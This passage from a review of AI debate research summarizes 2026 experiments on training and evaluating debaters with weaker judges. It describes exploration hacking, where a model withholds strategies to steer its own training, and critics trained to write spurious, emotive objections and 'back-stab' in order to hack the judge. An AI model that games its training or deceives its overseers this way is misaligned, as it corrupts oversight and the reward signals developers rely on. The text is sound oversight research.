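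The developer first has to show that training has converged on an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A reward that has stopped rising doesn't prove this, because training may have settled on a mediocre strategy that small changes can't improve. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary gradient-based training would reach such an equilibrium. They cite a proof that computers can solve simple games of this kind efficiently, but those games are small enough that every strategy can be listed in a table.

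A model could also deliberately avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the models have not missed large rewards they could have earned, but they admit that nobody knows how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward then falls sharply, the two were not at an equilibrium.

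All of this assumes a trustworthy judge, since a model that explores thoroughly will also find the judge's weaknesses. The judge's random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Buhl and colleagues expect to use a model that imitates human judges, so the humans must be right often enough and the model must imitate them faithfully. They note that a judge who sees only the last step may miss that a word changed meaning at an earlier step. Questioning a copy of the debater was meant to prevent this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include such questioning. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques do not support a strong safety case.

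### The first training run

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models in prover–estimator debate. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question about a story was correct. The prover and the estimator began as copies of the same Llama model, which had one, three or eight billion parameters depending on the run. GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the subclaims in place of a human, by majority vote over several attempts.

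The estimator trained on the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability p and the ruling y (1 for true, 0 for false):

penalty = (y − p)²

If the estimator gives a subclaim an 80% chance of being true, the penalty is 0.04 when the subclaim is true and 0.64 when it is false. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25. The prover trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compared three debates on each claim. It was rewarded for exposing subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for arguments that led to correct answers. A further penalty discouraged it from drifting from its starting point.

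Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. This follows the advice in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to let the estimator adapt before each change to the prover. Their runs with the smallest model lasted up to 100 iterations, or about 20 prover updates.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned. The small estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without rising steadily, and its Brier score kept fluctuating, though perhaps within a narrower range than without training. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, was almost flat. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The larger models did no better. Their Brier scores still fluctuated, and their prover rewards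 stayed near zero. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

The paper includes one debate from the three-billion-parameter model after training. Its first subclaim doesn't capture the original claim, and the next has no direct connection to the first. The estimator gives a probability near 50% at every level, although it has access to the story.

### Failing to learn or learning to deceive

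Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between incentives and optimization. They argue that the honest equilibrium may exist but that gradient-based training does not lead to it. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but say it does not refute the protocol. The limitations they list suggest simpler causes, including small models, shallow debates and no direct training in how to split a claim.

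Incoherent splitting could explain much of the result by itself. If a subclaim is unrelated to the claim above it, a ruling on it gives no information about the answer. Guan and Hou report that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. With three debates per claim, one bad ruling can decide which debate training reinforces. Under any theory of debate, a prover trained for 20 updates on such a signal, with a penalty for changing, would probably stay about the same.

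Model size alone is a less convincing explanation, since Arnesen and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter Llama clearly got better at winning debates on the same dataset. But that model was first trained to imitate good speeches, and it had a simpler format and thousands of comparisons to learn from. Guan and Hou skipped that preparation, but they plan to add much of it in future work, with more reliable rulings, a stock of coherent subclaims, and an estimator that is well calibrated before the prover starts training.

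Guan and Hou's experiment also changed the incentives it was meant to test. In the protocol, the estimator gains whatever the prover loses, and most of its reward depends on whether its own estimates agree from one level to the next. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on rulings on the subclaims. This is a reasonable simplification, but a failure under these rewards is weak evidence about the original ones. A useful control would train the same prover, for the same number of updates, on a plain reward for correct answers. If the prover learned from that reward but not from debate, the case for a mismatch would be much stronger. The paper also describes comparisons with a model that answers directly and with an ordinary debate with a challenger, but the only baseline results it reports are for an untrained prover and estimator.

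The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the agents settle on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. But the prover barely changed from the original model, so it can't have learned to exploit much. If it had learned to deceive, its reward and its distance from the original model would both have risen, and the judge would have accepted more false claims.

Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and their task offered little opportunity for it. Both debaters could read the story, and a reader can usually refute a false claim about a story by finding the right passage. To test the obfuscation problem from 2020, an experiment would need claims that both debaters know to be false, supported by arguments whose flaw neither can find. It could then measure how often such claims survive debate before and after training.

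## Better answers and dishonest critics: debaters that choose their own answers (2026)

Wells and colleagues got clearer results from a simpler game, in which a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a judge rules on the solution as a whole. They did the work in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2026 as an update on unfinished research. They knew of no earlier published experiment that trained language models to debate while letting them choose what to defend.

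### Why the proposer chooses

One reason to stop assigning sides was the 2018 rule that nobody should have to lie. The other was that Wells and colleagues expect developers to ask a trained model for a proposal and use it without holding a debate. They care most about AI systems that do alignment research, where a proposal might be an interpretation of results or a set of experiments to test a hypothesis. Training is therefore worth doing only if it improves the proposals, which it can't do when researchers assign the answers.

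This is why proposer accuracy became the main measure. Arcadia Alignment, a group that runs related experiments, also treats it as the most important one. Wells and colleagues would have preferred to measure truthfulness or honesty but found them harder to define. Mathematics problems have known answers, so another model can compare the proposer's answer with the correct one.

In the original game, both debaters state an answer. Wells and colleagues found that two copies of a model, when free to choose their answers, often gave essentially the same solution. They then agreed with each other or argued about details irrelevant to the core of the question. Giving one copy the job of criticizing the other's solution guarantees a disagreement, but it does so even when the solution is right.

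### The propose–critique–decide protocol

The longer version of the game has four turns that the judge can read, and goes like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private about the problem, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, then writes a critique.
3. The proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. The critic writes a final response.
5. The judge decides whether the solution is valid, and the verdict sets both rewards.

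The two-turn version goes straight from the first critique to the verdict. The critic speaks last in both.

Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, about three billion of which are active at a time. The weak judge was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of runs, the judge was the same Qwen model that the debaters started from. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, or 512 in all.

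Wells and colleagues compared four ways of training the proposer:

| Training | What the judge reads | What the proposer is paid for |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No judge | Matching the known answer |
| Consultancy | The solution | The judge's approval |
| Two-turn debate | Solution and critique | The judge's approval |
| Four-turn debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal and final response | The judge's approval |

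They expected RLVR to set a ceiling, since it directly rewards what they were measuring, and consultancy to set a floor. In consultancy, a weak judge would often misjudge the solutions, making the reward noisy, and a model with no opponent might learn to exploit the judge's biases, perhaps with tricks like those people use to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A good debate protocol would come close to the ceiling.

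Consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in the experiments with assigned answers, because the consultant tries to solve the problem and presents its own solution.

### More accurate proposers

Accuracy on problems held out from training rose in every run, including consultancy. With the weak judge, the four curves followed the predicted order, with RLVR highest, consultancy lowest and the two debate protocols in between. The reward in the two debate runs contained no ground truth. A proposer trained only on a much weaker model's verdicts therefore learned to answer correctly more often with a critic than without one.

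With the stronger judge, the order disappeared and the curves ran close together. Wells and colleagues had noticed that this judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly before any training. If a judge rarely errs, its approval is nearly the same as a match with the known answer, so consultancy is nearly equivalent to RLVR and a critic has nothing to add.

Whether debate is useful may depend more on how hard the problems are than on the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters. Qwen was a near-perfect judge because these problems were easy for it to check. On problems that Qwen often got wrong, a judge as capable as the debaters would make mistakes that a critic could correct. Wells and colleagues have started to think that developers may prefer to use their most capable models as judges. Developers would then need to know how debate performs when the judge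 and debaters are equally strong and the problems are hard for both, which these runs did not test.

### Critics that object to everything

The accuracy curves did not show a problem, but judge accuracy, which Wells and colleagues also tracked, fell sharply after the first 50 steps of the four-turn run with the weak judge.

A better proposer can cause part of such a fall, so Wells and colleagues also measured how often the judge rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't depend on how many solutions are correct. It rose sharply and accounted for most of the fall. With the stronger judge, it rose more slowly and by less.

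They read the transcripts to find out why. The critic had learned to write spurious critiques of every solution, good or bad, in harsh and emotive language. A typical complaint was that the solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof." The problems require only an answer, not a proof, so such an objection can be accurate but irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

In the four-turn game, some critics learned a second trick, which Wells and colleagues call back-stabbing. The critic agreed in its first turn that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its last. This probably works because the proposer's last turn comes between the two, when there is no objection to rebut, so the judge sees no reply to the objection.

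The debaters' instructions did not ask for this behavior, and even included a note about seeking the truth. Wells and colleagues think of such instructions as setting the debaters' initial behavior, while the turn order and reward rule determine how training changes it. A prompt can make honest critiques more likely at the start, but if they receive less reward, training will gradually remove them.

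Wells and colleagues saw an early hint of this before any training. In preliminary trials, the models learned from feedback in the prompt, with no change to their weights, and the debaters openly reasoned about how to persuade the judge. The researchers didn't think this resembled what reinforcement learning would produce, so they moved on to training.

They blame the spurious critiques on the critic always being rewarded for getting the solution rejected, never for being honest, and on its speaking last. They suggest patches, such as penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these would give a sound protocol or only lead to subtler tricks.

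The reward rule is probably a more basic problem than the turn order. Back-stabbing works because the critic speaks last, but a critic that spoke first would still get no reward for admitting that a solution was correct. Turn order still matters, as it did in the 2018 digit game. A proposer with the last word could at least point out that the problem didn't require a proof, though this might not persuade a small judge that had trouble resisting strong language.

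### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

The proposer can keep improving while the judge rejects more and more of its correct solutions, because training only compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Correct and wrong solutions can both score badly, as long as the correct ones score higher.

If acceptance pays the proposer 1 and rejection pays 0, its average reward is the acceptance rate in Zhou's formula, *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*, where *a* is the proposer's accuracy and *t* and *f* are the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Subtracting this from what each kind of solution earns gives the expected advantages:

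advantage of a correct solution = (1 − a)(t − f)

advantage of a wrong solution = −a(t − f)

As long as *t* is larger than *f*, training favors correct solutions. In an invented example, four of eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, those rates drop to 20% and 5%.

| | Before the critic bluffs | After |
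|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| Expected advantage of a correct solution | +0.25 | +0.075 |
| Expected advantage of a wrong solution | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 57.5% |
| Chance that the judge accepts more correct than wrong solutions | 90% | 51% |
| Chance that it accepts more wrong than correct solutions | 2% | 8% |

The judge now rejects four out of five correct solutions. Training still favors correct answers, but less than a third as strongly, and the signal is much noisier. A third of the time, the judge rejects all eight attempts, so the proposer learns nothing from the problem.

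If the proposer still improves, from solving half the problems to solving 90% of them, the average reward would fall from 0.65 to 0.185. A developer with no answer key would see only the reward, so the training run would appear to have failed.

By the same arithmetic, the proposer stops learning if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, because *t* and *f* are then both zero. It also stops learning if the judge starts to decide by the critic's tone alone, because correct and wrong solutions then have equal chances of surviving. If wrong solutions survive attack more often than correct ones, training makes the proposer worse.

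A less obvious danger is that when the critic gets more correct solutions rejected, training can reinforce wrong solutions that are rarely accepted. The acceptance rate for wrong solutions is an average, and some kinds will do better than others. Suppose the proposer happens on a kind that the judge accepts 30% of the time. Before the critic learned to bluff, a reward of 0.30 was far below the average of 0.65, so training would have eliminated this kind of solution. Afterwards, 0.30 is well above the average and also above the 0.20 that a correct solution earns, so training reinforces it.

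The method also breaks down when nearly every attempt is correct, because 1 − *a* is then close to zero and correctness hardly affects the advantage. If all eight attempts are correct and the judge accepts one, that one gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125. Training will then reinforce whatever made the judge accept that solution, such as its length or confident tone. This is more likely on an easy dataset.

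Proposer accuracy was still rising in the runs that Wells and colleagues plotted, so none of these breakdowns seems to have taken over. Correct solutions presumably kept an advantage because a critic has a stronger case when there is a real error to point to. It is unknown how long that advantage would have lasted.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Like Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Wells and colleagues think one could argue that the critics' dishonesty doesn't matter if developers only want the proposals, but they say it would be nicer if the protocol encouraged everyone to be honest.

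As the example shows, the reward can fall for good or bad reasons, and most training tasks would have no answer key to show which. Wells and colleagues point out that a developer could mix in some problems with known answers and track judge accuracy on those. This would show whether the critic had started to bluff, but not whether the proposer was still improving on the tasks without known answers, which are the reason for using debate.

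Bad verdicts also rule out some other uses of debate, such as helping a developer evaluate an important proposal before acting on it. A judge that has learned nothing and faces a critic trained to attack everything would reject most good proposals.

Finally, the model that writes the solutions also learned to bluff as the critic. An AI system that helps with alignment research would likely also review other people's results, and thousands of rounds of training to condemn good work would prepare it very badly for that. The study did not measure whether the habit carries over from the critic's role to ordinary use.

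### How far to trust the curves

The finding that debate beat consultancy under the weak judge deserves less confidence than the other main finding, because it rests on the order of a few curves, each from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say that their other experiments agreed with it, but they had not run a larger analysis, partly because of the cost. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so trying four settings three times each would have cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could have cost ten times as much.

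Wells and colleagues also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They tuned the debate prompts in trial debates without training, looking for versions in which the proposer's reward closely tracked its accuracy. Debate may therefore have started with a more accurate reward signal than consultancy, for reasons unrelated to the critic. They expect the effect of prompts to fade in long training runs, but in short ones like these it could account for a good part of the gap.

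The models also had little room to think, since each stretch of private reasoning and each speech was limited to 768 tokens, well under a thousand words. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the starting model had already largely mastered the MATH problems and the limit artificially weakened it. Some of the improvement may then have come from learning to finish a solution in the space allowed, as probably happened in Samanta and colleagues' training on consensus. That would affect all four curves and needn't change their order, but it would mean the proposers learned less mathematics than the curves suggest.

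The judge hacking result is more believable. One run is enough to show that a critic can learn to bluff, and Wells and colleagues saw the same behavior with both judges. It appeared even though the debate prompts had been tuned for good behavior, which should have made it less likely. They expect it with other models and tasks under the same rules. The severity of the hacking is less certain. They put little effort into the Llama judge's instructions and were unsure about giving it three possible verdicts instead of yes or no. A judge with clearer instructions might have ignored complaints about missing proofs. The short reasoning limit may also have mattered, because a critic without the space to find a real error has more reason to invent one.

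The clearest missing comparison is with a critic that doesn't learn. Adding a trained critic gives the judge a second opinion and also gives the proposer an opponent that adapts to it. Only the adaptive opponent is specific to self-play. If an untrained critic helped the proposer just as much, developers could keep the second opinion without teaching a model to write spurious critiques. Wells and colleagues listed this as the control they most wanted, and Arcadia Alignment soon tested a version of it using best-of-N sampling in place of training.

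## When a critic helps the judge, and whether it needs training (May–July 2026)

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts, without training any model. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic (a copy of the same model) read the solution and declared whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge ruled on the solution. The critic's instructions counted agreeing with a correct solution as a win, so, unlike the critics that Wells and colleagues trained, it had no reason to attack one. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

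The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In CodeContests+, a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see everything the debaters saw.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight. It starts with a separate score for each of the two classes:

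F1 = 2 × right verdicts on that class / (2 × right verdicts on that class + all wrong verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because it scores zero on the wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-122B as both debaters and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the error rates on programming problems work out as follows for every 1,000 solutions:

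| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 160 | 87 |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The critic nearly halved the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted, and hardly changed how the judge treated correct ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the more important error to remove because, in their view, it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

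When training compares attempts with each other, rejecting a correct solution does harm, because that solution scores below its group's average and training discourages it. Accepting a wrong solution is still worse. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and the judge accepts one. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.875, and the model moves toward a mistake. If all eight are correct and the judge rejects one, the rejected attempt gets −0.875 and the other seven get +0.125 each, so the model only moves from one correct solution toward others. The difference can grow over a long run. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong solution, that kind earns full reward and the model can settle on it permanently. If the judge always rejects a certain kind of correct solution, training only shifts the model toward other correct solutions, provided that the judge accepts some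 of those.

### Three pairs out of five

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In the table, the critic's lead is how much better the critic is at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. This lead is calculated from the published error rates. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

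| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1) | Critic's lead (macro-F1) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | +19 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +18 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +12 | 100% → 100% |
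| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +1 | 67% → 53% |

The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims.

The gap in general ability between debater and judge doesn't predict whether debate helps. The larger Qwen debater solved 74% of the programming problems and its judge 65%, one of the narrowest gaps in the set, yet debate helped this pair a lot. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap, 65% to 52%, and debate had no effect. The fact that checking is easier than solving for these models doesn't matter much either, because it was true of every debater, including those in the two pairs that didn't benefit.

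Two of the published transcripts show what checking involves. One problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least *n*, though the smallest possible is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a target of 3, got a tree whose subtree sizes added up to 5, and rejected the program.

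In the other, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that the program fails when the input is zero. The judge responded with a table of test cases, in which it invented a special rule for zero that the program doesn't contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions held in the first three pairs and both failed in the last two, so the evidence from only five pairs can't separate them. The checking rates are also uncertain because another model, Claude Opus, labeled the judge's behavior from the transcripts, and no human spot-checked the labels. Labeling error probably can't explain the fall from 82% to 31%, but it could explain smaller differences.

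### A better judge has less to gain

The best evidence for the first condition comes from an experiment in which Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge. They gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a judge as big as the debaters. They also tried giving the judge simpler instructions that no longer told it to distrust the proposer and construct an independent test.

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
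|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

Debate's score hardly changes, but the judge's score without a critic does, and with the strongest combination the gain is no longer significant. About half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse on its own, so 7.3 points is the better estimate for this pair.

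The steady score of about 0.84 is close to what the critic would get if its own opinion counted as the verdict (0.856). This suggests another explanation, that the judge mostly adopts the critic's view. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a rewritten post on the same project, reports figures consistent with this. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, since those are the ones a good critic gets wrong. But the post also says that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping," which is hard to reconcile with the paper's near-perfect checking rates. The judge may carry out the steps of a check and still adopt the critic's view.

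The judge's tendency to follow the critic is harmless when an honest critic helps label answers, because the label is then roughly the stronger model's verdict. It is a bad sign for training, because a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution would be arguing for rejection to a judge that tends to agree with it.

A commenter on the post called the setup a "scaffolded grader," since the critic may agree with the other side and nothing makes the two compete. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. The same commenter suspected that using macro-F1 favored debate, because judges that balance acceptances and rejections score higher on it. Elasky and colleagues replied that random judges with the same acceptance rates as the Qwen judge would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairs.

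They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. This is the *t* − *f* that sets the strength of the proposer's training signal in the formula for Wells and colleagues' experiment. For the larger Qwen pair, J rises from about 0.34 in consultancy to 0.62 in debate, so a correct solution's expected advantage would be nearly twice as large in debate.

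### One critique is enough, at least for labeling

The speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. Dropping them cut the cost of a debate between the larger Qwen models from about six cents to two. A second consultant could not replace the critic. When Elasky and colleagues added one, with its own solution, on the programming problems, the judge did no better with the larger Qwen pair and worse with the smaller one.

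One-sided advocacy can make the judge's verdicts worse, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. The post also tests olympiad-level math problems, where gpt-oss's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution without any speeches, so debate only undid the harm done by the proposer's defense. For the larger Qwen pair, the score rose from 0.641 with the solution alone to 0.709 when the judge also saw the critic's opening. The comparison with the solution alone matters more to a developer deciding whether to add a critic, because RLAIF usually shows the judge only the answer.

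Bad answer keys can also distort such comparisons. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to make the judge accept 90% of wrong solutions, against 30% when it saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks. One task was to list a series of dates with both ends included. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the correct count in its test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, but the benchmark marked them wrong. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

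These results suggest that a critic is most useful to judges of middling ability, since strong judges don't need one and weak judges can't use one. Carro and colleagues' mixed results with model judges, some as small as four billion parameters, also suggest that a large gap in ability isn't enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that in debates on a set of factual questions, the judge's success rose with its general ability, while the debaters' success did not depend on theirs. A developer could find out where a judge falls by checking a small set of labeled problems before training begins, as Elasky and colleagues recommend.

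### Best-of-N as a substitute for training

Better verdicts don't guarantee a better proposer, and none of these experiments optimized the debaters. Arcadia Alignment did so in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), with sampling in place of weight updates and proposer accuracy as the measure. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. The judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with each critique and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score came from the probabilities of those two words:

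score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This gives a tree with 2,500 scored endings. Some experiments added 20 rebuttals to every critique, which raised the number of endings to 50,000 and cost about $500 per problem for the debaters alone.

Best-of-*n* here draws *n* options from a pool of N, with repeats allowed. When all N scores are known, a formula gives each option's chance of selection without any drawing. If *r* is the option's rank, with N for the best, then:

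chance of selection = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above this option. The second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, the best has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10, so raising *n* imitates a player that has learned to score higher.

The procedure applies this rule first to the critic and then to the proposer. For each solution, it ranks the critiques by how far they lower the score, computes each critique's chance of being selected, and averages the scores weighted by those chances. This average is the solution's value under attack. The procedure then ranks the solutions by this value and computes each one's chance of being selected in the same way. Proposer accuracy is the total chance of selecting a correct solution.

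An invented tree with three solutions and two critiques of each shows the effect. Only solution A is correct.

| Solution | Score with no critique | Score after each critique | Value, random critique | Value, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| B (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A best-of-2 critic picks the more damaging of two critiques with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75, so B's value is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25. A best-of-2 proposer picks the first-, second- and third-ranked solutions with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Without a critic, A ranks last and the proposer hacks the judge, with an accuracy of 11% compared with 33% for a random choice. With a random critique, A ranks first and accuracy rises to 56%.

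Optimizing the critic then lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 56%. A stronger critic helps only if it changes the ranking. For example, if B's two critiques had left it with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, B would beat A by 0.60 to 0.55 against a random critique. Against the best-of-2 critic, B would drop to 0.40 and A would win.

### A critic helped, but a stronger critic didn't

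Arcadia Alignment ran this on 28 problems that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time, drawn from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an easier predecessor of the grid puzzles above) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that a computer can check). When the proposer was optimized against the judge alone, its accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell as the judge's score rose. The same selection raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by about 20 points, so judge hacking did not occur on every benchmark.

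Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, and on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F it countered the judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on miniF2F it lowered accuracy while making the proposer's solutions more convincing. As a control, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate did better than this control on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but worse on miniF2F.

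The benefit of rebuttals seems to contradict Elasky and colleagues' findings, but the critics had different roles. In their study, the critic could agree with a correct solution, which left the proposer little to answer. Arcadia Alignment instructed its critic never to concede, so the critic attacked every correct solution and the proposer could use a rebuttal to correct the false objections.

In contrast, optimizing the critic or the rebuttal made no detectable difference on any of the three benchmarks. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 problems chosen with a looser filter. On LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before answering changed little, except that the proposer did better without a critic.

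Results on some problems differed from the average. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input that made the program fail. On one, no critique contained a working counterexample, and stronger selection lowered accuracy.

In one of the successes, the judge was right to reject the solution, but the critique that persuaded it contained a false calculation. The problem asks for the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every node of a tree made of several equal arms joined at the center. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique tried small cases, kept concluding that the formula fit, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong one tried two arms of length one, gave the true answer as 4 against the formula's 6, and brought the score down to zero. The formula is wrong there, but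 the true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first tip and, on average, four more to reach the other.

### Is a prompted critic enough?

If these results carry over to training, they weaken the case for self-play, since developers could prompt a fixed critic and train only the proposer, which would also take less compute. Arcadia Alignment itself concludes only that its results leave open whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

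One reason is noise, since the estimates rest on fewer samples as selection gets stronger. A best-of-10 critic puts about 65% of its weight on the five most damaging of the 50 critiques, so a few lucky or unlucky critiques can change a solution's rank. With 28 problems, a small benefit could easily go undetected.

The comparison also has a strong baseline, because the "unoptimized" critic's score is an average over all 50 critiques, while a training run might sample only one. In a follow-up comment on the study, a reader separated the effect of averaging from that of choosing the harshest critique. Averaging over many critiques gave a large benefit, and choosing the harshest added very little, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. A fixed critic may therefore be enough only if developers generate several critiques of each solution, though some of the noise from single critiques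 would average out over a long training run.

Pressure on the proposer matters more. For a proposer in training, adding a fixed critic is equivalent to improving the judge, and Liu and colleagues' results with reasoning judges show that even a better judge can have a weakness that the proposer learns to exploit. A critic that also learns is supposed to help at that point, because it can respond to the new exploit. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, accuracy against the fixed critic was mostly still rising when selection stopped, though in some cases it showed signs of starting to level off or fall. The experiments may therefore have ended just before a trained critic would have started to help.

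Best-of-N also cannot apply what worked on one problem to the next. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains a phrase that fools the judge on any problem. A pool of 50 solutions has about a 5% chance of including it, and selecting it would affect only that problem. In a training run with 512 debates per step, like the one by Wells and colleagues, the phrase would appear about once every two steps, and training could make it more common on all problems. The same applies to critics, which in that run learned to use harsh language against every solution. The untrained critics here already objected to every solution because their instructions required it, so the experiment could not show whether optimization would make an honest critic dishonest.

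In another respect, best-of-N is too powerful. In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a commenter compared it to giving the debater a perfect model of the judge. Selection uses the judge's actual reaction to each argument, including reactions to accidents of wording. A trained model has to predict what will work, and it can learn only patterns that recur. Arcadia Alignment defends the method by citing earlier research on reward models, which found similar curves of accuracy against reward for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning going further along them. The group adds that this correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

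Arcadia Alignment also handicapped the critics by turning off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money. A critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt it. A critic that could think first might gain more from optimization, or might do so well without optimization that there would be even less to gain. A full training run comparing a frozen critic with one that learns would directly test whether training the critic helps.

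## Debate training against a weaker judge at Google DeepMind (August 2026)

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported debate training runs with more capable models and harder problems than Wells and colleagues had used. They wanted to know whether a critic could prevent answers from getting worse while the reward keeps rising, as usually happens in training against a model judge.

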